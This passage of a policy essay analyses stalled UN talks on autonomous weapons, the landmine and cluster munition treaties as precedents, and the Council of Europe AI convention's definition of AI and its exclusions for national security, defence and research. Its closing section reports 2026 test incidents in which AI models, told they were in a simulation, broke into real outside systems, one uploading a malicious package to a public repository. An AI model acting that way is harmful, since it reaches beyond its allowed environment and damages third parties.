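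On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which would codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The CCW is already a framework that leaves rules to its protocols, so a framework protocol would have deferred them a second time. The phrase was dropped after a few hours, and supporters of a treaty moved to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

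At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still authorised states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

日本時事新聞 reports that under the final document, the experts must draft an instrument by consensus that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. They must also recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for a week in March 2027 and a week at the end of that summer. The parties also formally endorsed the September report.

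The experts have moved from collecting elements of an instrument to writing one, which is real but slow progress. The word "elaborate" does not legally prevent them from drafting treaty language. The pro-treaty states mainly lost the presumption that a treaty was the goal. Even their original proposal would not have guaranteed a protocol, because Russia or the United States could still have blocked its adoption in 2028.

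### What the governments wanted

The United States argued in a working paper that a voluntary text would be easier to revise as technology changed and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its point about revision is reasonable, but a protocol with a technical annex could be almost as easy to update.

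Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes Russian delegates repeatedly taking the floor on the last day with objections and small amendments. According to Løvold, diplomats said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

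Other governments may have found it convenient to leave the objections to Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

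Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under a consensus rule, that fear helps the government that cares least about a result, because each concession by the others brings the text closer to its position.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, had to find wording that all 128 parties could accept. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half empty.

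The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest.

### Did the definition cause the deadlock?

Diplomats have argued about what an autonomous weapon is since the talks began, which may partly explain why there is no protocol. Some of the disagreement is genuine, because autonomy is a matter of degree. The same missile can need an operator's approval in one mode and fire by itself in another. A broad definition covers ship defences that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one can miss the drones that worry people most.

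Supporters of a treaty have also resisted compromise on the definition. In 2025 Austria warned against accepting a "low-quality definition" just to reach consensus, because it could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Austria had good reason to worry, because a treaty that covered only a few kinds of autonomous weapon might leave the impression that all the others were permitted.

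The evidence of delay is stronger, however, especially the order of events in 2026. All the states in the expert group, including Russia and the United States, accepted a working description in September, but the negotiating mandate still failed eleven weeks later. Russia reportedly refused the expressions "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". None of the objections that Løvold records from the last night concerned what an autonomous weapon is.

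The main arguments against a protocol, that existing law is sufficient or that a voluntary text would be better, also do not depend on how autonomous weapons are defined.

Opponents have sometimes made the definition harder to write. In one earlier round, Russia and the United States objected to naming human control and autonomy as critical issues for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. It is hard to define an autonomous weapon without discussing autonomy. In 2017 Russia told the group that the main problem was the lack of working examples. The war in Ukraine has since provided some, but Russia still opposes binding rules.

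The September description may be less settled than it looks. Governments could accept it easily because no duty depended on it. If the parties attached a ban to it, governments would probably reopen the wording, and each would try to exclude its own weapons. Still, it seems likely that the dispute over definitions delayed the talks somewhat in the early years and that opposition to binding rules stopped them in 2021 and 2026.

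If a frontier-AI treaty leaves its definition to a protocol, a government that dislikes the protocol could therefore spend years debating the definition, in apparent good faith, before it had to admit that it opposed the rules. Settling the definition at signature would stop the government from hiding its opposition this way, though it would not change the government's mind.

### Leaving the convention: landmines and cluster munitions

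Supporters of stricter rules have twice given up on the CCW and made a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 its parties tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Canada held a conference that October and invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Negotiators in Oslo could make decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. Fourteen months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty on schedule.

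The negotiators wrote the definition of an anti-personnel mine into the Ottawa treaty itself. The CCW's 1996 text covers mines "primarily designed" to explode near a person, which allows a manufacturer to claim that a mine has some other main purpose. The Ottawa treaty dropped "primarily", which accounts for much of the difference between the two definitions. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and for a change that would have let it keep the anti-personnel mines it packs with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

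Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions. Governments opened talks in Oslo in February 2007, adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. The treaty defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it. Without this exception, several European armies would have had to give up shells they owned.

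Both groups of negotiators therefore settled difficult definitions in under two years, partly by bargaining over exclusions and partly because the states most likely to object had no veto. The drawback is that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel belong to neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

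The treaties have still had a considerable effect. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped, even among states that never joined. But the absence of the military powers can lead members to leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Each of them borders Russia, which never accepted the ban.

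Campaigners have wanted to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons outside the convention in the same way since at least 2021, when talks there deadlocked. Amnesty International UK compared that deadlock to the conditions that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and Fortune (2021) reported a view that it might be the best opportunity in years. Løvold now writes that states serious about the subject will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states have begun to explore an alternative, with discussions spreading from Geneva to New York in 2025. The 163 votes for the October resolution suggest plenty of support, although a resolution commits a government to far less than a treaty does.

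In 2024, Japan's government argued for working within the CCW because effective rules need all the relevant states, including those with the most advanced technology. A treaty outside the CCW would bind Japan if it joined but would not restrict its neighbours' weapons.

The same objection applies with more force to frontier AI. Dozens of the countries that joined the mine treaty had mines of their own, so they reduced actual stockpiles by complying. Most countries have no frontier models to give up. If the United States and China stayed out, even a precise definition of frontier AI would apply to very few models in the countries that joined.

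## The Council of Europe AI convention: its definition of AI and its route to later instruments

The Council of Europe defined AI much faster than diplomats in Geneva have defined an autonomous weapon. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022 and finished a treaty text in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member governments, adopted the text that May. Article 2 of the treaty defines AI, but no clause requires the parties to define frontier AI later.

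### Article 2, phrase by phrase

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that may influence physical or virtual environments. The definition's second and final sentence adds that systems vary in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

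"Machine-based" means that the system runs on computers. The phrase excludes a group of officials following a manual, but it doesn't exclude any software. An objective is explicit if a programmer states it, and implicit if the system picks it up from examples or from the wording of a request. Nearly all software serves some purpose, so the mention of objectives also excludes very little.

The important word in the definition is "infers". In the explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) contrasts AI with simpler software that follows rules written only by people. A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage falls outside the definition because a person supplied the whole method, while one that learned from old payslips to flag likely errors is covered. The report does not settle harder cases, such as a trend line that a spreadsheet fits to sales figures.

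The definition lists outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", and the words "such as" make the list open-ended. Including "content" brings in chatbots and image generators. An output only has to be capable of influencing an environment, which can be virtual, so a change to a computer file is enough.

Autonomy is how much a system acts without human involvement, and adaptiveness is whether it keeps changing after release. Article 2 sets no minimum for either, so a system that a person supervises at every step and that never changes after release still qualifies as an AI system.

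### Where the wording came from

The drafters took the definition from the OECD, which had revised its own on 8 November 2023. Karine Perset of the OECD presented the new version to the drafting committee, according to a Council of Europe (2023) meeting report. The OECD's 2019 definition covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The revision dropped "human-defined", made inference the central test and added "content" to the listed outputs. ChatGPT, which mainly produces content, had been released a year earlier.

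The drafters had tried two other definitions that year.

| Draft | Test for an AI system | Who could develop the definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | Uses statistical or other mathematical methods for tasks that people associate with human intelligence, and assists or replaces human judgment | Each party, in its domestic law |
| July 2023 | Uses such methods, and either generates content or assists or replaces human decisions | The Conference of the Parties, by interpretation |
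| December 2023 | The OECD's test | No provision in the article |

The definition of AI in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (January 2023) depended on what people commonly associate with human intelligence, which changes as machines improve. For example, few people now think reading a printed page aloud needs a human mind. The draft also defined four other terms, including "lifecycle" and "provider", but the final treaty defines only "artificial intelligence system".

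The July version, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is more relevant to deferral. It would have let the Conference of the Parties interpret the definition "in a manner consistent with relevant technological developments", and so keep it up to date without any parliament ratifying a change. But the clause was only a proposal by the committee's chair, and the committee had not yet discussed it. It had been removed by 18 December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published the results of the second reading.

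Article 23 gives the parties a weaker power to make recommendations on how to interpret the convention. According to the explanatory report, these recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference of the Parties could therefore recommend that governments interpret some duty more strictly for frontier models, but a government that disagreed could decline to do so.

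Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition. The main difference is that the act makes autonomy part of the definition, by requiring that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under the act, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional, as it is in the convention.

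A larger difference is that the AI Act also defines general-purpose models. Under the version adopted in 2024, the EU presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belong in the strictest tier. European legislators started from the same broad idea of AI as the treaty's drafters and added a narrower category within it. The treaty's drafters could therefore have added a category for frontier AI while keeping the broad definition in Article 2.

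### A spam filter and a frontier model

A simple spam filter shows how little it takes to meet the definition. Suppose that half of a company's past mail was spam, and that the word "jackpot" appeared in 5 per cent of the spam and 0.05 per cent of the wanted mail. When a new message contains the word, the filter estimates the chance that it is spam:

5 ÷ (5 + 0.05) = 0.99, or 99 per cent

The filter infers, because it learned the connection from old messages rather than from a written rule about jackpots. If an employee had instead set the mail server to block one particular address, the server would be following a human rule and would fall outside Article 2.

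| Element of Article 2 | Spam filter | Frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-based | Runs on a mail server | Runs in a data centre |
| Objective | Keep unwanted mail out | Follow instructions, along with any aims it acquired in training |
| Inference | Estimates from a message's words whether it is spam | Works out from a request what to write or do |
| Output | A decision to deliver or block | Text, code, plans and decisions |
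| Environment | An inbox | Files, websites and sometimes machinery |
| Autonomy | Sorts mail without approval | Can work for hours without approval |
| Adaptiveness | May learn from mail that users report | Often fixed at release, though developers can update it |

Both systems meet the definition, and nothing in it distinguishes them. It doesn't mention training compute, capability or the size of the developer. It includes a sentence on how systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness, but that sentence attaches no duties to those differences.

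Article 3 excludes defence, national security and much research, and limits the convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This test doesn't separate large systems from small ones either. An asylum office's spam filter interferes with someone's rights if it discards an appeal just before the deadline, and so does a frontier model that drafts a wrongful refusal.

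### Duties that rise with the risk

The convention adjusts duties to risk instead of sorting systems into classes. Under Article 1(2), governments must take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 applies this to risk management, requiring governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, repeat the process over a system's life, monitor for harm and keep records. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate".

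These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use. A small program that ranks applicants for housing benefit could therefore need stricter rules than a frontier model that writes advertisements. This approach is sensible for discrimination, where the harm usually depends on how an organisation uses the system. It works less well for a frontier model, which has no single intended use when its developer releases it and can do harm in a setting nobody planned for.

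The convention also provides no scale for combining severity and probability. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is ten. One government might treat the model like any other product it expects to kill ten people. Another might ban it because the worst case is so bad, and a third might decide that the worst case is too unlikely to regulate. All three could argue that they had graded their measures as Article 1(2) requires.

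The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that this discretion is deliberate. Each party balances the competing interests and decides whether a system has a "significant" effect on human rights. The duties on remedies and procedural safeguards apply only to systems that meet this threshold. Parties may regulate by risk category or concentrate on "certain pre-defined categories" of system. A government could therefore create a category for frontier models in its own law and count this towards compliance, but it doesn't have to.

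Negotiators also weakened some of the wording that would have mattered most for frontier AI. Under the July 2023 draft, governments had to consider how long a harm would last and whether it could be reversed. The final Article 16 mentions only severity and probability. Duration and reversibility appear only in the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The draft also required governments to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the final text, they must "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban, and each government decides which uses are incompatible.

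After finishing the treaty, the drafting committee produced HUDERIA, a shared method for assessing risks and impacts, and adopted it in November 2024. This guidance could make national assessments more alike, but no party has to use it.

### Whether this is deferral

The Council of Europe's convention leaves the treatment of frontier models mainly to each country's national law, rather than to later protocols. It has no counterpart to the 1985 resolution that asked for a protocol on CFCs by 1987.

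The treaty refers to later instruments in two places. Its preamble recognises the convention's "framework character" and says that further instruments may supplement it on "specific issues". Article 23 requires the parties to consult periodically, including on "possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention". Neither passage gives a subject or a date for a later instrument, whereas the biodiversity convention at least named a subject.

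An earlier draft of the preamble, from January 2023, was more specific and referred to "further binding or non-binding instruments" on AI in particular sectors. By July the drafters had removed the reference to sectors and the words "binding or non-binding". The final wording allows for an instrument on almost anything, including frontier AI, but gives less indication of which instruments the drafters had in mind.

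Articles 26 to 36, the closing articles, cover national oversight bodies, other agreements, amendments, disputes, signature, accession, territory, federal states, reservations, withdrawal and notices, but none provides for protocols. The list of events that the Secretary General must announce includes amendments but not protocols, and nothing in the treaty commits the parties to define advanced AI. The ozone and climate conventions, by contrast, each have an article on how the parties adopt protocols.

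Governments could still legally negotiate a protocol on frontier AI without a protocol clause, if enough of them wanted one. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 has no such clause either, and its provisions on consultation and amendment closely resemble those of the AI convention. Governments opened a protocol to it on racist and xenophobic material for signature in January 2003, fourteen months after the convention, and another on electronic evidence in 2022.

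The Council has also written a clearer mandate. Its 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine expressly provides for protocols that develop its principles in specific fields. That convention opened for signature weeks after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, and governments opened a protocol banning human cloning nine months later. This is an encouraging precedent for responding quickly to a new technology, but the negotiators managed it partly by leaving each country to define "human being". The Netherlands then interpreted the term to mean only people who have been born. A protocol on frontier AI could similarly pass quickly and leave the definition of "frontier" to national law.

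### How the parties could change the treaty

Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must approve it, after hearing the conference's opinion if the conference did not propose the amendment itself. The amendment enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it, so a single party can block it by taking no action.

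Requiring unanimity is stricter than the ozone rule, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The explanatory report defends unanimity as a way for the convention to "evolve in a uniform manner". It also says the drafters meant the procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and thought governments could make major ones through amending protocols. An amending protocol is a separate treaty that changes the original and can set its own conditions for entry into force.

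Amending protocols can be slow to take effect. In 2018 the Council of Europe opened one for signature to modernise its 1981 data protection convention. By mid-2025 the protocol still had fewer than the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

An additional protocol seems the most practical route for frontier AI. It would add duties for the states that join it and leave the convention unchanged. No reluctant party could block it by refusing to ratify, but it would bind only the states that join, which might not include the countries with leading developers. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation, which requires the treaty to be in force and every party to agree.

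The conference will have little momentum of its own because it has no annual session. It meets "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The same requirement for consensus has left the parties to the UN climate convention without a voting rule.

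A dispute over votes is likely. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026), EU governments state that they will seek 27 votes, one for each member state, although only the EU itself is joining. If the 20 other signatories all ratified and had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own. With only four other parties, it would hold 27 of 31. The other parties can refuse, because adopting the rules requires consensus. In that case, the European Commission should propose that EU countries be allowed to join individually.

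The same decision leaves open who would negotiate a later agreement on AI. The EU joined this convention alone because the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act, but it would decide again how to divide the work with its members for any future agreement or amendment.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. No further ratification appears to have followed by early December.

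The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland signed in March. The most recent signatories were Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, in the first half of 2026. Six of the eleven non-European states that took part in the negotiations have not signed, including Australia and Mexico.

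The EU ratified the convention at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three, and four more ratifications are needed. The drafters had lowered the threshold from six, including four members, in the January 2023 draft.

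The EU's decision to join without its member states joining separately makes the threshold harder to reach. At least for now, it excludes 27 of the Council's 46 members, leaving 19 that could supply the three required member ratifications. Fifteen of these have signed. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if all four missing ratifications arrived on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature. The climate convention required fifty ratifications and entered into force less than two years after adoption.

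None of this suggests strong opposition. Governments may be in no hurry to ratify a treaty that requires few changes to their laws. But until the treaty enters into force, it has no Conference of the Parties to consider any supplement.

The Council of Europe has replaced the drafting committee, whose mandate ended in 2025, with a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, according to its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Council has announced no protocol on advanced models. Some pressure for further rules concerns discrimination. The equality committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, has called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from gender bias and technology-facilitated abuse.

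### A definition that lasts and duties that add little

The drafters wanted a definition abstract enough "to stay valid despite future technological developments". They probably succeeded, because Article 2 names no technique beyond inference. A new way of building models is therefore unlikely to raise the doubts that gene editing raised under the biosafety protocol. For the same reason, they left "lifecycle" undefined and gave examples of its stages, from planning to retirement, only in the explanatory report.

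Civil society groups had also called for a broad definition and scope, in a joint statement reported in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). They had reason to, because a definition limited to frontier AI would leave out simple scoring systems that can deny people jobs or benefits. Using the OECD's wording also makes it easier for governments to fit the treaty to their own laws.

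The definition of AI in Article 2 of the Council of Europe convention covers nearly everything, and it is durable partly because so little depends on it. No one has had to use it to decide which companies must pay for tests or delay a release. Governments would fight over those questions when defining "frontier". The climate convention's definition of greenhouse gases was also durable partly because little depended on it.

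Critics can find support for their view of the duties in the explanatory report, which says that no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures, so they can sometimes comply by keeping existing laws. Administrative guidance can be enough, and for private companies, voluntary measures may be too. The EU will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

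The criticism is slightly overstated for ordinary uses of AI. Parties must have independent bodies to oversee compliance and must report to the conference within two years of joining. Where a system significantly affects human rights, the people concerned must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. A country without such procedures would have to create them.

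The criticism is largely right for frontier AI. A government can meet every duty in the convention without deciding which models are the most capable or treating them differently from the rest. The EU does single out the most capable models, but under its own AI Act, and it would have done so without the treaty. If Canada or Japan ratifies, it will have no obligation to adopt the EU's distinction or make one of its own.

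## The Council of Europe AI convention: what it excludes for national security, defence and research

The Council of Europe's negotiators could agree on a very broad definition of AI partly because they argued over the treaty's scope in a separate provision, Article 3. The article covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it lets governments leave out national security, puts defence outside the treaty and excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. In her report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) called scope the most disputed provision throughout the negotiations.

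An exclusion is harder to revisit than a deferred definition, because a later protocol would have to reverse a decision governments have already made.

### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe says in its explanatory report that these private actors include companies under contract to a public authority. A firm that runs a fraud detector for a benefits office would be covered.

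For other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a government only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The government must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

By October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had lodged declarations with the Council of Europe on how they would cover private actors. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to them without qualification. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, a list that doesn't mention development. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but didn't say what they would be. The remaining signatories, including the United States and the United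 Kingdom, don't have to declare their approach until they ratify.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. A government can still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, so it extends to private contractors. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. But the treaty doesn't define national security, and it gives no outside body the power to decide whether a government has interpreted the term too broadly.

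Article 3(4) excludes defence from the treaty altogether. If a government applied the same rules to its army, it would do so under its own law, and the treaty's other members would have no say.

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, systems that later become available should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A model that never leaves the laboratory therefore remains excluded, but the exclusion is temporary for a product that reaches users, so a careful developer would keep records from the start.

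Two provisions apply to research despite the exclusion. Article 25(2) requires governments to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. Article 13 calls on them to enable supervised environments for testing.

### How the exclusions grew

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded only defence. It treated companies and public bodies alike and expressly covered research. It allowed certain individual rights, such as human review of a decision, to be restricted for national security where this was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The draft also banned several practices, including public authorities' use of biometric AI to identify people, whereas the final treaty bans no practices outright.

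| Draft | Companies | National security | Defence | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Same duties as public bodies | Ground for restricting some rights | Excluded | Covered |
| January 2023 | Within scope, like public bodies | No exclusion | Excluded | No exclusion |
| July 2023 | No distinction in the scope article | Only exceptions that existing law allows | No exclusion in the scope article | Excluded unless tests or use could affect rights |
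| December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Exclusion proposed | Several options |
| Final text | Each state chooses its measures | No duty to apply the treaty | Excluded | Excluded until available for use, unless tests could affect rights |

The wording on national security loosened in the last months of drafting. One of the options in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft exempted AI used "to protect essential national security interests", if the activities complied with international law. The final text omits "essential" and replaces "to protect" with "related to the protection of" and "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, a lawyer could have argued that an agency lost its exemption by breaking human rights law, but that argument is harder to make under the final text.

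According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security but eventually gave way to the EU, which wanted it excluded. American officials reportedly thought that democracies should not make exceptions for themselves in a treaty that might become a global standard. They also thought that imposing duties on security agencies would keep out governments such as China's, which would not accept them. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate to include national security. EU law leaves it to the member states, which had just insisted on excluding it from the AI Act.

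Hoxtell's account rests on a few interviews. His sources for the American position are a government negotiator and a civil society representative, and only the representative is cited for the argument about China. If he is right, the exclusion stems more from the division of power between the EU and its member states than from any judgment that rules on intelligence services would be harmful.

The defence exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. The drafters copied the Statute's wording.

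The research exclusion first appeared in the July 2023 draft, as a proposal by the committee's chair. Rights groups wanted the treaty to cover every stage of a system's life, and some wanted compulsory assessments at the design stage. Governments feared that rules on research would stifle innovation, and argued that the risks to people arise when someone uses a system. Only this exclusion later became narrower in an important respect. The July draft excluded research on any AI system, including those already on sale, while the final clause excludes only research on systems not yet available for use.

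### The dispute over companies

The negotiations nearly failed over how to treat companies. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on the use of AI by public bodies. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the Biden administration could not promise to regulate companies through its executive powers alone. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. The Commission replied that AI can violate someone's rights whoever uses it, and the AI Act already covered both public bodies and companies.

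To resolve the dispute, negotiators considered applying the treaty to companies either by default, with governments able to opt out by declaration, or only where a government opted in. By January 2024 the talks were at a stalemate, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

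Hoxtell describes the result as an opt-in, which is roughly right, but a government that declines to apply the treaty's principles to companies must still address the risks those companies create and declare how it will do so. The Commission secured the declaration requirement. Many European governments accepted the weaker text because they cared more about wide membership than strict rules, and their own companies would be subject to the AI Act anyway. All five countries that had threatened to stay out signed.

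### The drafting group and the objections

Governments settled the final compromise in a drafting group closed to civil society. The 68 civil society and industry representatives observing the talks could speak in the full committee but not in this group. The United States proposed the restriction, according to a Euractiv report cited in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process to draft EU AI treaty*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, objected that non-European governments could join the drafting while civil society could not (CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*).

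According to Hoxtell, the United Kingdom and some EU states also wanted confidentiality, and the Commission, which had at first favoured open drafting, gave in. Governments gave ordinary reasons for private talks, saying that a closed group would work faster and let them speak more frankly, since negotiating positions had been leaking. But Ævarsdóttir, whom the rule also kept out, reported that the compromise on scope reached the full committee too late for meaningful analysis.

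During the negotiations, dozens of organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which urged governments to treat companies and public bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Amnesty International also opposed a blanket exemption for research.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which gives an opinion on draft treaties but cannot change them, asked for amendments on 18 April 2024 by a vote of 66 to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. In *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly proposed deleting the defence exclusion and replacing the national security clause. Under these changes, a government could have restricted the treaty's provisions only for activities "necessary to protect its national security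 or national defence interests".

Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to search travellers' messages. Under the adopted text, the government need not apply any of the treaty to the search. Under the Assembly's version, the government could probably justify not telling suspects about the search, but it would struggle to explain why the agency couldn't keep records or check the system for errors.

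Ævarsdóttir pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. A security measure that interferes with rights such as privacy needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe had sent its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Assembly for an opinion. Despite her argument, Article 3 of the treaty the ministers adopted in May is almost word for word the same as in that draft.

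The phrase "blanket exemption", used by critics and by Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), fairly describes this treaty. Intelligence services still cannot use AI however they like, because their governments' other human rights obligations bind them. But the exclusion removes the treaty's requirements for risk assessments, record-keeping and independent oversight. It also removes the duty to report, since Article 24 requires reports only on activities under Article 3(1), so other parties may never learn what a government has left out.

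### One frontier model under Article 3

If Norway ratified the convention and a Norwegian company developed a frontier model, Article 3 would treat the model differently depending on who used it and why.

| Activity | Clause | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company tests the model in a sealed environment | 3(3) | Outside the treaty |
| The company tests it on real patients' records | 3(3) | Inside, because the test could interfere with privacy |
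| Staff use it to screen job applicants | 3(1)(b) | Inside, because Norway applies the treaty's obligations to companies |
| The social affairs ministry buys it to assess benefit claims | 3(1)(a) | Inside, with full duties |
| An intelligence agency pays the company to adapt it | 3(2) | Norway need not apply the treaty |
| The army uses it to plan operations | 3(4) | Outside the treaty |

If the company were in Ukraine, its screening of job applicants would be subject only to whatever other measures the Ukrainian government had chosen.

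Internal use is the hardest case. The treaty doesn't specify whether a model is "available for use" when only the developer's own staff can use it. Using the model to screen job applicants seems clearly to count, because it affects people outside the laboratory. But if engineers use it only to write code for its successor, the company could argue that it is still doing research and that nobody's rights are at stake. The EU's AI Act does not fully fill this gap. The recitals of the version adopted in 2024 exempt a developer's own model from the duties on models if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

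Article 3(3) mostly leaves out the period before an AI system's release. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because a highly capable model can do harm during that period. It may have access to the company's code and computers, and a thief could copy it. Governments that want a frontier treaty because of these risks would need rules that apply before release.

Adapting the model for the intelligence agency is national security work, but the original training stays within the treaty if the company also intended the model for civilian customers. If the agency had commissioned the model from the start, Norway could have excluded the training too. A government could therefore keep a leading model out of the treaty by funding it early as a security project.

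### The testing incidents of 2026

Article 3(3) distinguishes tests that stay in the laboratory from tests that can affect people outside it. Events in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about which kind they are running. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

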